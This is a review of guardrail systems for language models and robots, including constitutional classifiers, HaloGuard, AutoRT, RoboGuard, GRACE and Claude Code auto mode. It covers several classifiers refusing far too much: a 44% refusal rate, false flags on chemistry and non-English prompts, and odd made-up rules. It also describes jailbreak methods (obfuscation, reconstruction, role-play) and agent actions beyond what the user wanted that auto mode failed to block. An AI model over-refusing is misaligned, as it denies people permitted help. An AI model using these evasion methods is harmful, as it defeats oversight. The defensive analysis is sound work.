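None of the 113 submitted reports succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gave, no report succeeded on more than five, and the best red teamer succeeded on six across all their reports. The red teaming took an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so the paper's headline figure of "over 3,000" hours is cautious.

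One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. The researchers traced it to a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the response, and they didn't count it against the classifiers. Excluding it is reasonable if the aim is to measure the classifiers, but a real attacker would still have received the answers.

The more successful red teamers mostly used innocent-sounding paraphrases or elicited very long answers that happened to cover many items on the checklist. Sharma and colleagues argue that they were exploiting the grading more than defeating the filter, and that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than unguarded ones. This is plausible for the long answers but less convincing for the paraphrases, because if a milder question produces the same facts, the filter has still failed to block them.

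The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for any public chatbot. A filter that blocks so much is harder to get past, so this test alone couldn't show that a usable filter would withstand attacks.

### From partial leaks to a failed project

Sharma and colleagues used a simple calculation to estimate how much the partial leaks would help an attacker. They assumed a project with 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and a 95% chance of success at each step with an unguarded model. They also assumed that, with the prototype in place, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a fully detailed answer, which still gives a 95% chance of success, and a 40% chance of getting a half-detailed one, which gives 50%. The average chance of success per step is then 77%.

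An attacker with a 95% chance of success at each of 50 steps has about an 8% chance of completing them all. At 77% per step, the chance falls to about 0.0002%. That is a roughly 36,000-fold reduction, and the paper's simulation gives about 100,000-fold. The reduction is so large because a modest difference at each step compounds over 50 steps, assuming that the steps are independent and the attacker gets one try at each. In practice, as the researchers acknowledge, people notice when something has failed and ask again. The model explains why a defence that stops only some attacks can still be worth having, but its output shouldn't be read as a measurement.

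They also compared the parts of the defence on a sample of the red teamers' prompts. About 16% succeeded against a helpful-only model and 14% against the normal safety-trained one. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The success rate against the helpful-only model was surprisingly low, probably because the red teamers had altered the questions so much that some prompts would no longer elicit the original information even from a model with no safeguards.

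### Three refusal rates that measure different things

The researchers then built improved versions. They expanded the permitted list, reset the thresholds, used more varied training data and replaced the classifiers with smaller ones based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They reported these refusal figures:

| Classifiers | Constitution | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teamed prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | About 44% | Share of traffic refused |
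| Improved version | The same broad field | About 1.74% | False positives on traffic |
| Improved version | Chemical weapons only | 0.38 percentage points | Refusals added to those of the unguarded model |

The first two rows cover the same field, so the fall from 44% to 1.74% is mostly due to better training and less cautious thresholds. The third row uses a narrower constitution, so the classifiers have fewer subjects to make mistakes on, and its figure includes only the *extra* refusals. These figures don't show how much of the fall from 1.74% to 0.38% came from improved classifiers. The red teamers didn't target either improved version, so their results apply only to the version that refused 44%.

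The 0.38 percentage-point increase also rests on a small sample, amounting to a difference of about 19 in 5,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, reports that the increase wasn't statistically significant.

Results were worse for people asking about chemistry. Among 1,000 chemistry conversations from a public collection, the guarded model itself refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%. On chemistry exam questions, the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of a general set but 26% of a graduate-level one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same robustness, so the mistakes should become less common as classifiers improve. An average over all traffic obscures this problem because most people aren't asking about chemistry.

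The narrower system needed an estimated 23.7% more computation than the model alone. Sharma and colleagues calculated this from Anthropic's prices per token and a sample of real traffic, in which the average input was about 19,300 tokens and the average answer about 600. Nearly all the extra computation therefore came from processing users' long inputs a second time.

### The automated test and the prompted classifiers

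For the chemical-weapons version, the researchers used thousands of generated jailbreaks instead of human attackers. They combined known techniques with new ones and discarded any prompt that failed against a helpful-only model. To test whether the classifiers generalized, they used 5,681 attempts with transformations absent from the training data. The jailbreak success rate fell from 86% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone to 4.4% with the classifiers. No single transformation produced answers to all ten target questions.

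The 86% is higher than the 14% for the same sort of model on the red teamers' prompts because the automated test kept only attacks known to work on an unguarded model. The automated test therefore gives a cleaner estimate of what the classifiers add, but it uses a fixed list of attacks, while a person can adapt after a failure.

The researchers compared their classifiers with an ordinary model asked whether a text is harmful. They tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet with instructions alone, with instructions to reason first, and with 32 examples from the training data. The trained classifiers were built from a smaller model, but they caught more attacks and added fewer refusals than any of these, and they cost less to run.

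This is good evidence for training on a large set of examples, but it doesn't show that a model does badly when given detailed rules in its prompt. The basic prompts described chemical-weapons harm in general terms and left out the constitution's lists of restricted and permitted categories, so a model prompted with a full policy might have done better.

### The public demonstration

In February 2025 Anthropic invited anyone to attack a version of the system that guarded against chemical-weapons questions. Over about a week, 339 people made more than 300,000 attempts, an estimated 3,700 hours of work. Their goal was to get the model to answer eight questions. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants then did. Anthropic judged that one had used a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

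The successful methods included disguising the output, role-playing, and replacing suspicious words with innocent ones. The grader, a Claude model, refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one question, so participants often had to run it again.

Anthropic points out that the demonstration helped attackers in two ways. They learned immediately from the grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try it out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it could normally have investigated suspicious users and fixed weaknesses. Both points are fair, but someone still found a universal jailbreak within a week. After the demonstration, the claim that no red teamer had found one was true only of the earlier prototype, which had a 44% refusal rate.

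### Judging the answer with the question

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts from two general weaknesses in the first design. *Reconstruction attacks* break a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces that the model then reassembles. *Obfuscation attacks* get the model to disguise its answer. An output classifier that can't see the question may be unable to tell what a disguised answer means.

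These attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly when no disguise was used. Two such attacks lowered its accuracy to 49% and 32.3%. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

Their remedy was an *exchange classifier*, which checks the request first and then keeps checking the answer alongside the request as the answer is written. The researchers didn't need a new training method, because their existing input classifier worked well when given both sides of the conversation. The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers, since a larger model now had to check the output.

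Paid red teamers tested four designs, this time with eight questions. A *high-risk vulnerability* was an attack that got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. This standard is looser than the one for a universal jailbreak. The nine reports from the first programme that succeeded on more than six of ten questions would roughly have met it.

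| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Relative cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 13 in 695,000 queries | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier had less than half as many vulnerabilities per query as the older design, but its rate is based on only two successful attacks. If the two systems were equally easy to break and the 15 successful attacks fell at random among all the queries, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer about a quarter of the time. The real uncertainty is larger because queries aren't independent. A single skilled red teamer may send thousands of them and account for several of the successes.

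All three later systems judge the answer together with the question, so it is reasonable to pool their results. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the older design. By the same calculation, chance alone would produce a difference this favourable about 4% of the time. This is better evidence that judging the question and answer together helps, but the test conditions also differed. For the last two systems, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions with their checklists, and raised the rewards for universal attacks. The systems also guarded different models.

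The time it takes to find an attack is another rough measure of difficulty. Red teamers found four attacks on the older design that got the model to answer all eight questions at half detail, and they reported spending an average of 27 hours finding each one. They found one such attack on the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours.

### A cheap first check

The next system used less compute by checking in two stages. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a larger one, which decides whether to refuse. The small classifier's threshold for flagging an exchange can be very low because a false alarm only leads to a second check. It sent about 10% of traffic to the larger classifier.

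The small classifier uses about a third as much compute per exchange as the large one. The second stage adds about a tenth on average, so the two stages together use less than half the compute of running the large classifier on every exchange. The complete system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, although much of that reduction came from newer models and more efficient software. Updating the large classifier would have cut compute by a factor of three even without a first stage.

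No attack in the bounty programme got this system to answer all the questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. In a footnote, however, Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty programme measures only what its participants can do with the time and rewards on offer, and better-equipped attackers can do more.

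### Probes on the model's own activations

Even a small classifier has to process the whole conversation again. The final system avoids most of this work by using the guarded model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. A *linear probe* multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds them up and turns the result into a probability of harm:

p = σ(W · ψ + b)

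Here ψ is the list of activations, W and b are learned, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Since the model has already computed ψ, the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimated about 377,000 operations per token for a probe, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

Training the probe exposed a problem with the first system's loss function, which compares every partial score with the label of the whole answer. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to something harmful. The loss pulls the paragraph's score towards 1 in the harmful answer and towards 0 in the other, so the classifier ends up scoring it at about 50%.

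The researchers made two changes. First, they averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word couldn't trigger a refusal. Second, they gave each position t a weight based on its averaged score z_t:

w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_j / τ), summed over all positions j

Training then minimises the sum of w_t · BCE(y, σ(z_t)). With τ at 1, an answer with only two positions, scoring −2 and 2, would put about 98% of the weight on the second. In a harmful answer, the probe therefore learns mostly from the passage that looks harmful and little from an innocent opening. In a harmless answer, the weight also falls on the most suspicious passage, so training heavily penalises a confident false alarm, which is appropriate when one high score ends the answer.

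On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, the best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless science questions. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. However, the attacks were fixed in advance, so nobody could adapt them to the probe.

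In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to the separate classifier. The decision on those exchanges then depends on a combined score, weighted 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. In 198,000 queries over an estimated 1,736 hours, red teamers found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, but no universal jailbreak. This is encouraging, but the older design would have averaged fewer than four such vulnerabilities over the same number of queries. Cunningham and colleagues don't report whether the experts who broke the two-stage system also attacked this one.

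### What the 0.05% and the 40-fold saving compare

The final system flagged 0.05% of all queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during a one-month *shadow deployment* that began in December 2025. The system processed real traffic, but its decisions did not affect users. Some of the flagged queries may have been harmful, although Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries and an 87% drop from the original system.

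The 87% drop compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, which covered only chemical weapons and came from about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. The rebuilt version of the older design is a better comparison because its constitution covered the same broad field as the final system's. It refused 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about 32%. The exchange classifier and the two-stage system both refused less traffic than the final system, so the probe's main advantage is that it needs less compute.

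The saving is 40-fold relative to the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four, and about 29-fold relative to the rebuilt older design. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, so a company would have little financial reason to leave the filter off.

Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks, as the 128-token error had in the first programme. A robot's governor has the same weakness, because even a perfect rule is useless if the command reaches the motor before the rule is applied.

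### HaloGuard 1.0

Anthropic hasn't released the weights of its classifiers, and the first paper withholds some details for security, so outsiders can't repeat these tests. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes an attempt to build similar classifiers openly. Its two models, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, are free to download. They check only the user's prompt, but Astroware AI plans to cover the AI's answers in later releases.

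The constitution covers far more than weapons, with 29 files on harmful subjects, from fraud to self-harm, and 17 on harmless ones. Together they are divided into 2,940 subcategories. Nearly 1.26 million training examples came from this structure, about 65% of them harmless.

Astroware took the idea of permitted categories further than Anthropic did. Each harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart that shares its topic and much of its vocabulary but has a legitimate purpose, such as history, law or medicine. For example, arson is paired with fire investigation. If "accelerant" appears equally often in both, the classifier can't use the word to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones and has to learn to use their purpose instead.

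On seven public benchmarks, the smaller model wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. It had the highest average score among the open models in the comparison, some of which were over 30 times larger. The larger model did slightly better overall, but its error rates are uncertain because two of the report's tables differ. One gives 4.7% false positives and 7.7% false negatives, and the other gives 3.5% and 9.6%.

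These figures aren't comparable to Anthropic's 0.05%, because benchmarks contain a much higher share of borderline prompts than ordinary traffic does, and no paid red teamers spent weeks trying to defeat HaloGuard. Astroware also modeled its own examples on the training portions of several of the same benchmarks. It kept the test portions out, but the familiar style may still have raised HaloGuard's scores.

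Astroware reviewed 1,420 of the errors and judged that 77% of the apparent false negatives were harmless prompts with the wrong label, such as a request for a joke about men, while only 3% of the false positives were mislabelled. Correcting for this lowers the smaller model's false-negative rate to 3.1%. Some of the examples are convincing, but the company judged them by its own constitution, which the model had also learned, so the corrected figure partly measures how well the model's classifications match the company's.

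The classifiers' clearest failure is flagging harmless prompts in languages other than English. An early version was trained on translations of only the harmful examples, and it learned to treat non-Latin writing as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Astroware then translated both harmful and harmless examples into 46 languages, which helped but didn't solve the problem. In its multilingual test, the smaller model still flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indian and Nepali languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 22.1% in English. With the larger model, the first two rates were still 60.7% and 52.6%. Astroware attributes this to limited training data in those languages and says they need more examples near the boundary between harmful and harmless.

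## Systems that put written rules in a separate checking component

Constitutional classifiers learn from written rules and then check text. Several newer systems check a machine's actions before it takes them, as Arkin's governor did, and most of them keep their rules as sentences that a language model reads while the machine runs. These systems differ in how much of the decision that model makes.

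### AutoRT and the robot constitution

Google DeepMind built AutoRT to collect training data with a fleet of robots. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes seven months of use in four office buildings, with one person supervising three to five mobile robots. A robot drives up to some objects, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) describes the scene, and a language model proposes tasks, such as wiping the table. The team couldn't hand-code a rule for each task in advance because they didn't know what the model would propose, so they wrote a "robot constitution" in English and put it in the prompt.

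The first three rules of AutoRT's robot constitution adapt Asimov's laws. Ahn and colleagues dropped the clause about allowing harm through inaction, because these robots can do little to prevent harm. They also ranked self-protection above obedience, because people were more likely to endanger the robots than the reverse. Three safety rules exclude tasks that involve living things, sharp objects or electrical devices. Two more rules account for the robot having only one arm and being unable to lift anything heavier than a book.

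AutoRT includes the constitution in the prompts for two models. The first proposes tasks. The second either assigns each task a method of carrying it out or rejects the task and names the broken rule. In one trial, it rejected cutting paper with scissors under the rule about sharp objects. AutoRT picks at random from the accepted tasks. The reason given for a rejection may help a person reading the records, but the robot doesn't use it to replan.

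The team tested the rules in five scenes containing people, sharp objects and lifelike toy animals. The table gives the share of tasks that were both safe and feasible.

| Prompt for proposing tasks | No filter | Filter without the constitution | Filter with the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for unsafe tasks | 27% | 26% | 87% |
| Contains no rules | 18% | 15% | 57% |
| Contains the constitution | 70% | 67% | 83% |

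Adding a second model without the rules made almost no difference, so the improvement came from the rules rather than the extra check. With the constitution in both prompts, the filter removed 10 of the 15 unsuitable tasks but also 10 of the 35 acceptable ones.

In a sample of ordinary use, 31 of 259 proposed tasks were unsuitable. The filter caught 17 of them and also rejected 28 acceptable tasks. The 14 it missed were all meant for human operators controlling the robot remotely, and the operators rejected them.

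AutoRT uses learned models both to propose tasks and to check them, and Ahn and colleagues say that prompting a model doesn't guarantee it will follow the prompt. They therefore added conventional safeguards, including an automatic stop when the force on a joint exceeds a threshold. They cite Asimov and Constitutional AI as inspirations, but not the ethical governor.

### Constitutions generated from images

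AutoRT's rules were handwritten, so they covered only the hazards their writers thought of. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), also from Google DeepMind, used models to write the rules instead. The process started with ordinary pictures from robots and head-mounted cameras. A vision-language model suggested a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator added it to the picture. The vision-language model then wrote instructions that would be good or bad in that scene, along with rules to prevent the bad ones, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being."

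The best constitutions came from going through a long list of such rules and adding each one only if it neither repeated nor conflicted with the rules already included. The researchers then had a model amend the rules by repeatedly generating a case in which a rule gave the wrong result and rewriting the rule to cover it. For example, Asimov's first law forbids injuring a human, which would rule out life-saving surgery, so the amended version requires the robot to minimise harm.

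To compare constitutions, the team built the ASIMOV benchmark from the altered images, American hospital reports of injuries, and moral dilemmas. The score is the percentage of cases in which the model's judgment of whether an instruction is undesirable matches people's. They tested 339 constitutions on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, each under two conditions. In the second, they prompted the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still obey its constitution strictly.

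| Constitution | Normal | Values swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Nine rules from Anthropic | 86.4% | 69.8% | 78.1% |
| 32 rules generated from science fiction, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules generated from images, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The averages overstate how useful constitutions were under normal conditions. Without a constitution, the model had to say whether an instruction was undesirable, the judgement that the second prompt told it to reverse, whereas with one it had to say whether the instruction broke the rules. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that this puts the model without a constitution at a disadvantage. In the normal condition, the best generated constitution scored only about four points higher than no constitution, and the three words "Do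 no harm" scored 86.3%, so most of the judgement seems to come from the model's earlier training. The top score is probably slightly inflated, since it is the best of 339 on the same questions.

Long, specific constitutions worked better in the swapped condition, where the prompt had corrupted the model's values. This is because a model can apply "do not exit the fenced area" without the idea of harm it needs to apply "do no harm". However, the 128-rule version runs to about 300,000 characters, far too long for most people to review properly. Amending the rules didn't always help. Five rounds raised one set of 32 rules from 68.7% to 80.6%, while ten rounds lowered Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%.

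Generated rules can also be strange. One barred robots from touching door handles without adult supervision. In a live demonstration, the model flagged cutting a banana as a violation of a rule protecting fragile items.

Sermanet and colleagues propose putting the constitution in a "safety brain", a physically separate component that would check every instruction before it reached the robot's body. They haven't built it, but they tested a second model as a checker in seven driving situations, assuming that the main model had already issued a harmful command. The checker caught all seven commands with some constitutions, and also with no constitution when the prompt asked it to reason first and warned it about manipulation. Seven cases are too few to establish much, but a second check without written rules was useful here, unlike in AutoRT. The check is entirely learned and carries no guarantee,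 and the paper doesn't cite the ethical governor either.

### RoboGuard and the translation into logic

A model that reads a rule and judges an action in one step can misread the rule or misjudge the action. RoboGuard uses a language model to interpret the rules and logic for the final check. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues tested it on a wheeled robot whose planner was also a language model in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025).

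The interpreting model receives the written rules, a list of the robot's commands, and a map of named regions and objects. It doesn't receive the user's request, so a hostile request can't persuade it directly. It writes constraints in *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "always", F means "eventually" and ! means "not". In one of the published examples, the translation goes like this:

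1. The written rule is "Do not harm anyone".
2. The map places a person in a region called ground_21.
3. The model reasons that driving there could lead to a collision.
4. It writes the constraint G(!goto(ground_21)), meaning that the robot must never carry out the command to go to ground_21.

The planner had proposed going to ground_21 and exploring it. RoboGuard's second stage converts the constraints into an *automaton*, a set of states with rules for moving between them, and runs the plan through it one action at a time. A plan that ends in an accepting state goes ahead unchanged. Here, the plan's first action broke a constraint, so RoboGuard judged the plan unsafe.

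When a plan fails, the algorithm published by Ravichandran and colleagues replaces it with the safety constraints. A robot can satisfy a ban on going somewhere by standing still, so this is closer to vetoing the plan than to modifying it, although they describe the result as following the plan as far as safety allows.

The team tested seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as hitting a pedestrian, with ten wordings of each in three simulated settings. Under the strongest attack prepared in advance, the robot carried out 92.3% of unsafe plans without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The rate with RoboGuard rose to 5.2% when the attacking software could also see RoboGuard's internal state. On a physical robot, RoboGuard cut the rate from 100% to 0% over 35 requests. This result is encouraging, but a filter that missed 8% of attacks would still have about a 5% chance of stopping all 35.

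RoboGuard didn't block any of the safe tasks, but these were easy cases, such as inspecting a plant or counting chairs. The constraints in the example would also have stopped the robot from inspecting any person, to protect privacy. A rescue robot would need different rules, so the team replaced the privacy rule with one against obstructing first responders, which required only an edit to the text. In a test with the new rule, the robot could answer questions about injured people, and RoboGuard still cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 97.5% to 2.5%.

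Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the second stage always returns a plan that satisfies the constraints, whatever the planner proposes. They take the constraints as given, however, so the proof doesn't cover the learned step that writes them. The failures came from that step, for example when the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In one set of tests, removing the model's step-by-step reasoning raised the rate of successful attacks from 4.3% to 12.8%, although the logic hadn't changed.

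The published example contains two smaller slips of this kind. The model's reasoning requires the robot to leave a doorway "immediately", but its formula, G(goto(doorway_1) → F(!goto(doorway_1))), requires the robot to leave only eventually. The model also bans a region called construction_1, which has no effect because the map calls that region construction_area_1. This did no harm, because a person was standing in the construction area and the first rule had already banned it under the right name. The programmers of Arkin's landmark rule could check their formula before the mission, but RoboGuard writes new formulas whenever the map changes, so a person would have to check them while the robot was working.

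*Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) had already used temporal logic to enforce constraints that people stated in ordinary language. Ravichandran and colleagues argue that such methods typically need someone to list the constraints by hand, which doesn't work in unfamiliar places. Their references, too, omit the ethical governor.

### GRACE

RoboGuard uses logic only after a language model has decided what a rule means in a particular scene. GRACE, which stands for Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt, uses logic for the moral reasoning as well. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, object to agents in which a single function settles both what would work and what would be right. If such an agent does something wrong, nobody can tell which consideration was responsible. GRACE divides the job among three parts:

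- The *Moral Module* uses a logic of obligation and permission to work out which types of action are allowed.
- The *Decision-Making Module* contains the original agent, which can be of almost any design, and chooses the most effective particular action within those types.
- The *Guard* checks that action and lets only permissible ones through.

The GRACE paper uses the example of a therapy assistant built on a language model. If a patient says there is no point in going on, the Moral Module might require an action of the type "assess self-harm risk". The language model would choose the words, and the Guard would check that they met this requirement. Unlike Arkin's governor, GRACE gives the agent the permitted types of action before it chooses what to do, which should reduce the number of proposals that fail the check.

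The Moral Module learns its reasons from a *Moral Advisor*, which might be a person, an expert committee or a constitution drawn up with public input. The advisor comments on particular cases, explaining what the agent did wrong, why it was wrong and what it should have done. The module stores this as a formal reason that people can inspect and dispute. Jahn and colleagues think Constitutional AI lacks such reasons, because its principles work through neural reasoning that nobody can follow.

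The difficult step is matching particular words to a type of action. "How have you been sleeping?" might be part of assessing the risk of self-harm or a way of changing the subject. Jahn and colleagues recognise this difficulty and leave the Guard's design open. They want the architecture to support formal verification and statistical guarantees. As with RoboGuard, though, a proof about the logic wouldn't cover a learned step that recognises types of action.

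The evidence for GRACE is so far mostly conceptual. Jahn and colleagues work through scenarios and point to two proof-of-concept implementations, one with reinforcement learning and one with a language model. They leave empirical evaluation to future work, so GRACE has no error rates to compare with RoboGuard's. They call the design a "governor", although their background section doesn't discuss Arkin's. Batzorig and colleagues, who proposed the mechanical conscience, place GRACE in the same line of work as Arkin's governor and Winfield's consequence engine.

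### Auto mode in Claude Code

Software agents can also cause harm, for example by deleting files or sending data to strangers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked the user to approve each command or change to a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most requests are probably harmless, so the 3% figure doesn't prove that users are careless. But by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had also written rules that approved some shell commands automatically, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

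In auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, a classifier judges the agent's actions in place of the user. gu-log (2026) describes three sets of written instructions that users can customise. The first defines which websites, code repositories and storage the agent may treat as internal. The second contains more than 20 default rules about what to block, such as destroying data or weakening security. The third lists exceptions, such as installing software that is already declared in the project. The classifier doesn't see the agent's reasoning (Doolpa, *Anthropic Launches Claude Code Auto Mode*, 2026), so the agent can't use that reasoning to persuade it to approve an action.

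Like the later constitutional classifiers, auto mode checks in two stages, here with a fast filter that tends to block too much and a slower model that reasons about whatever the filter has flagged. Anthropic's own tests, as gu-log reports them, gave these error rates:

| Test | Error counted | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
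| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Actions let through | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Actions let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can clear a false alarm but can't catch anything the first stage missed. Adding it therefore cut false positives about twentyfold but roughly tripled false negatives. The 17% figure comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

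At a false-positive rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 25 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block if errors were independent. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that roughly 10% of one customer team's sessions included a denial, and cites this as evidence that the classifier is useful. The classifier may be useful, but false alarms alone could produce a similar figure.

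A separate stress test, summarised in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, had much worse results. Its 128 scenarios were built from four routine jobs, such as deleting old branches of code and restarting services. The testers varied how precise the request was, how much the action could affect and how risky the setting was. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable ones (about 20%). Another Claude model labelled the actions, with human verification. The results suggest that the classifier has trouble when the user hasn't made clear what the agent may act on. The scenarios were designed to probe unclear limits on the agent's authority, so the 81% isn't an estimate of how often auto mode fails in ordinary use.

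Both sets of tests measure only whether an action went through, so they don't show whether a denial gives the agent a reason it can use to replan, or whether its next attempt is better.

Auto mode combines coded and learned checks. Fixed permission rules still apply before the classifier, except for some very broad rules that allow actions. Software can enforce a fixed rule exactly, but the classifier may misinterpret the written rules. BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* notes that Anthropic doesn't intend auto mode for work that requires zero risk.

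## What rules in plain language gain over hand-coded constraints

The table compares the main systems by where each stores its rules and what interprets them. It also includes gpt-oss-safeguard, a language model that classifies text according to a written policy the developer supplies (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025).

| System | Where the rule is | What interprets it | When it acts | What it can do | What record it leaves |
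|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkin's governor | A database of formulas | A logic program | Before each attack | Veto, modify, ask for a new plan | The constraint that blocked the attack |
| Winfield's consequence engine | Danger scores and weights in code | A simulator | Before each movement | Choose another action | The score of each action |
| Constitutional AI | Prompts during training, then the model's weights | A language model | During training only | Rewrite training answers | Critiques, if the developer keeps them |
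| Constitutional classifiers | Lists used to generate examples, then weights | A trained classifier | During the conversation | Veto | A score |
| AutoRT | A prompt | A language model | Before each task | Veto | The rule that the model named |
| RoboGuard | A prompt, then formulas | A language model, then an automaton | Before each plan | Replace the plan with the safety constraints | The formulas and the model's reasoning |
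| Claude Code's auto mode | Permission rules in code, and written instructions | Software, then a language model | Before each action | Veto | The decision |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | A policy supplied with each text | A language model | Whenever the developer runs it | Label the text, leaving the response to the developer | The label and written reasoning |

Arkin's governor decides each case by directly applying the formula a programmer wrote. When a rule is written in plain language, a learned model has to turn it into a decision, and most of the advantages and disadvantages of plain language come from that model.

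### Likeness and descent

Arkin's governor and the constitutional classifiers both sit between a component that proposes something and the people the proposal would affect. This similarity alone doesn't show that the classifiers descend from the governor. That would take historical evidence, such as a citation, a shared designer or reused parts.

The robot mediator for Parkinson's patients meets that standard, because Arkin helped design it and it reuses the older governor's blackboard and rule interpreter. Anthropic's systems don't meet it. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) described a prototype thirteen years before Constitutional AI, but none of Anthropic's three papers on Constitutional AI and constitutional classifiers appears to cite it or any other work on robot ethics. Bai and colleagues compare their principles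 with the earlier rules for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, and describe those rules as more carefully designed than their own.

Researchers who connect the two fields tend to do so through Asimov's laws of robotics. AutoRT's designers cite both the laws and Constitutional AI. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) begins with the Three Laws and says that similar principles have "resurfaced" in methods like Constitutional AI. Other people made these comparisons afterwards, so they are not evidence of what Anthropic's researchers had read.

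A missing citation can't rule out influence, since most people who work on AI have probably heard of Asimov. But engineers had good reasons to arrive at this arrangement independently. Auto GCAS, which was built to stop jets from hitting the ground, checks a pilot's commands in much the same way. For Constitutional AI itself, even the structural resemblance is weak, because the finished model has no separate component that checks anything. The evidence therefore supports only a resemblance between the governor and the classifiers.

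### The landmark rule on an unforeseen case

Suppose a robot has Arkin's landmark rule in two forms. The formula prohibits an attack if TargetDiscriminated and TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark are both true. The plain-language version is "Do not attack cultural property, including buildings used for religion, art or science." Enemy soldiers load a museum's paintings onto six army lorries and drive them out of the city through a kill zone. The robot correctly identifies the lorries as an enemy convoy.

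With the formula, the governor looks up two statements. The first is true, but the second is false because the road is miles from any landmark on the map. The prohibition therefore doesn't apply, but the obligation to engage enemy convoys does, so the governor goes on to choose a weapon. The paintings can't affect the result because no programmer wrote a statement about what a lorry is carrying.

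A language model receives the written rule, a description of the convoy and a radio message in which the museum says what is in the lorries. Paintings are cultural property, and the word "including" means that the rule isn't limited to buildings. A capable model would probably object to the attack, even though nobody had listed this case. A programmer could later add a statement about cargo to the formula, but the attack might already have destroyed the paintings.

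Without the message, however, the model would have only an enemy convoy to consider and no more reason to object than the formula had. If the enemy sent the same message about lorries full of shells, the formula would still give the right answer because it doesn't use the message, but the model might be misled. Because a system that can use any relevant fact can also be misled by false ones, RoboGuard and Claude Code's auto mode both withhold some context from the checking model.

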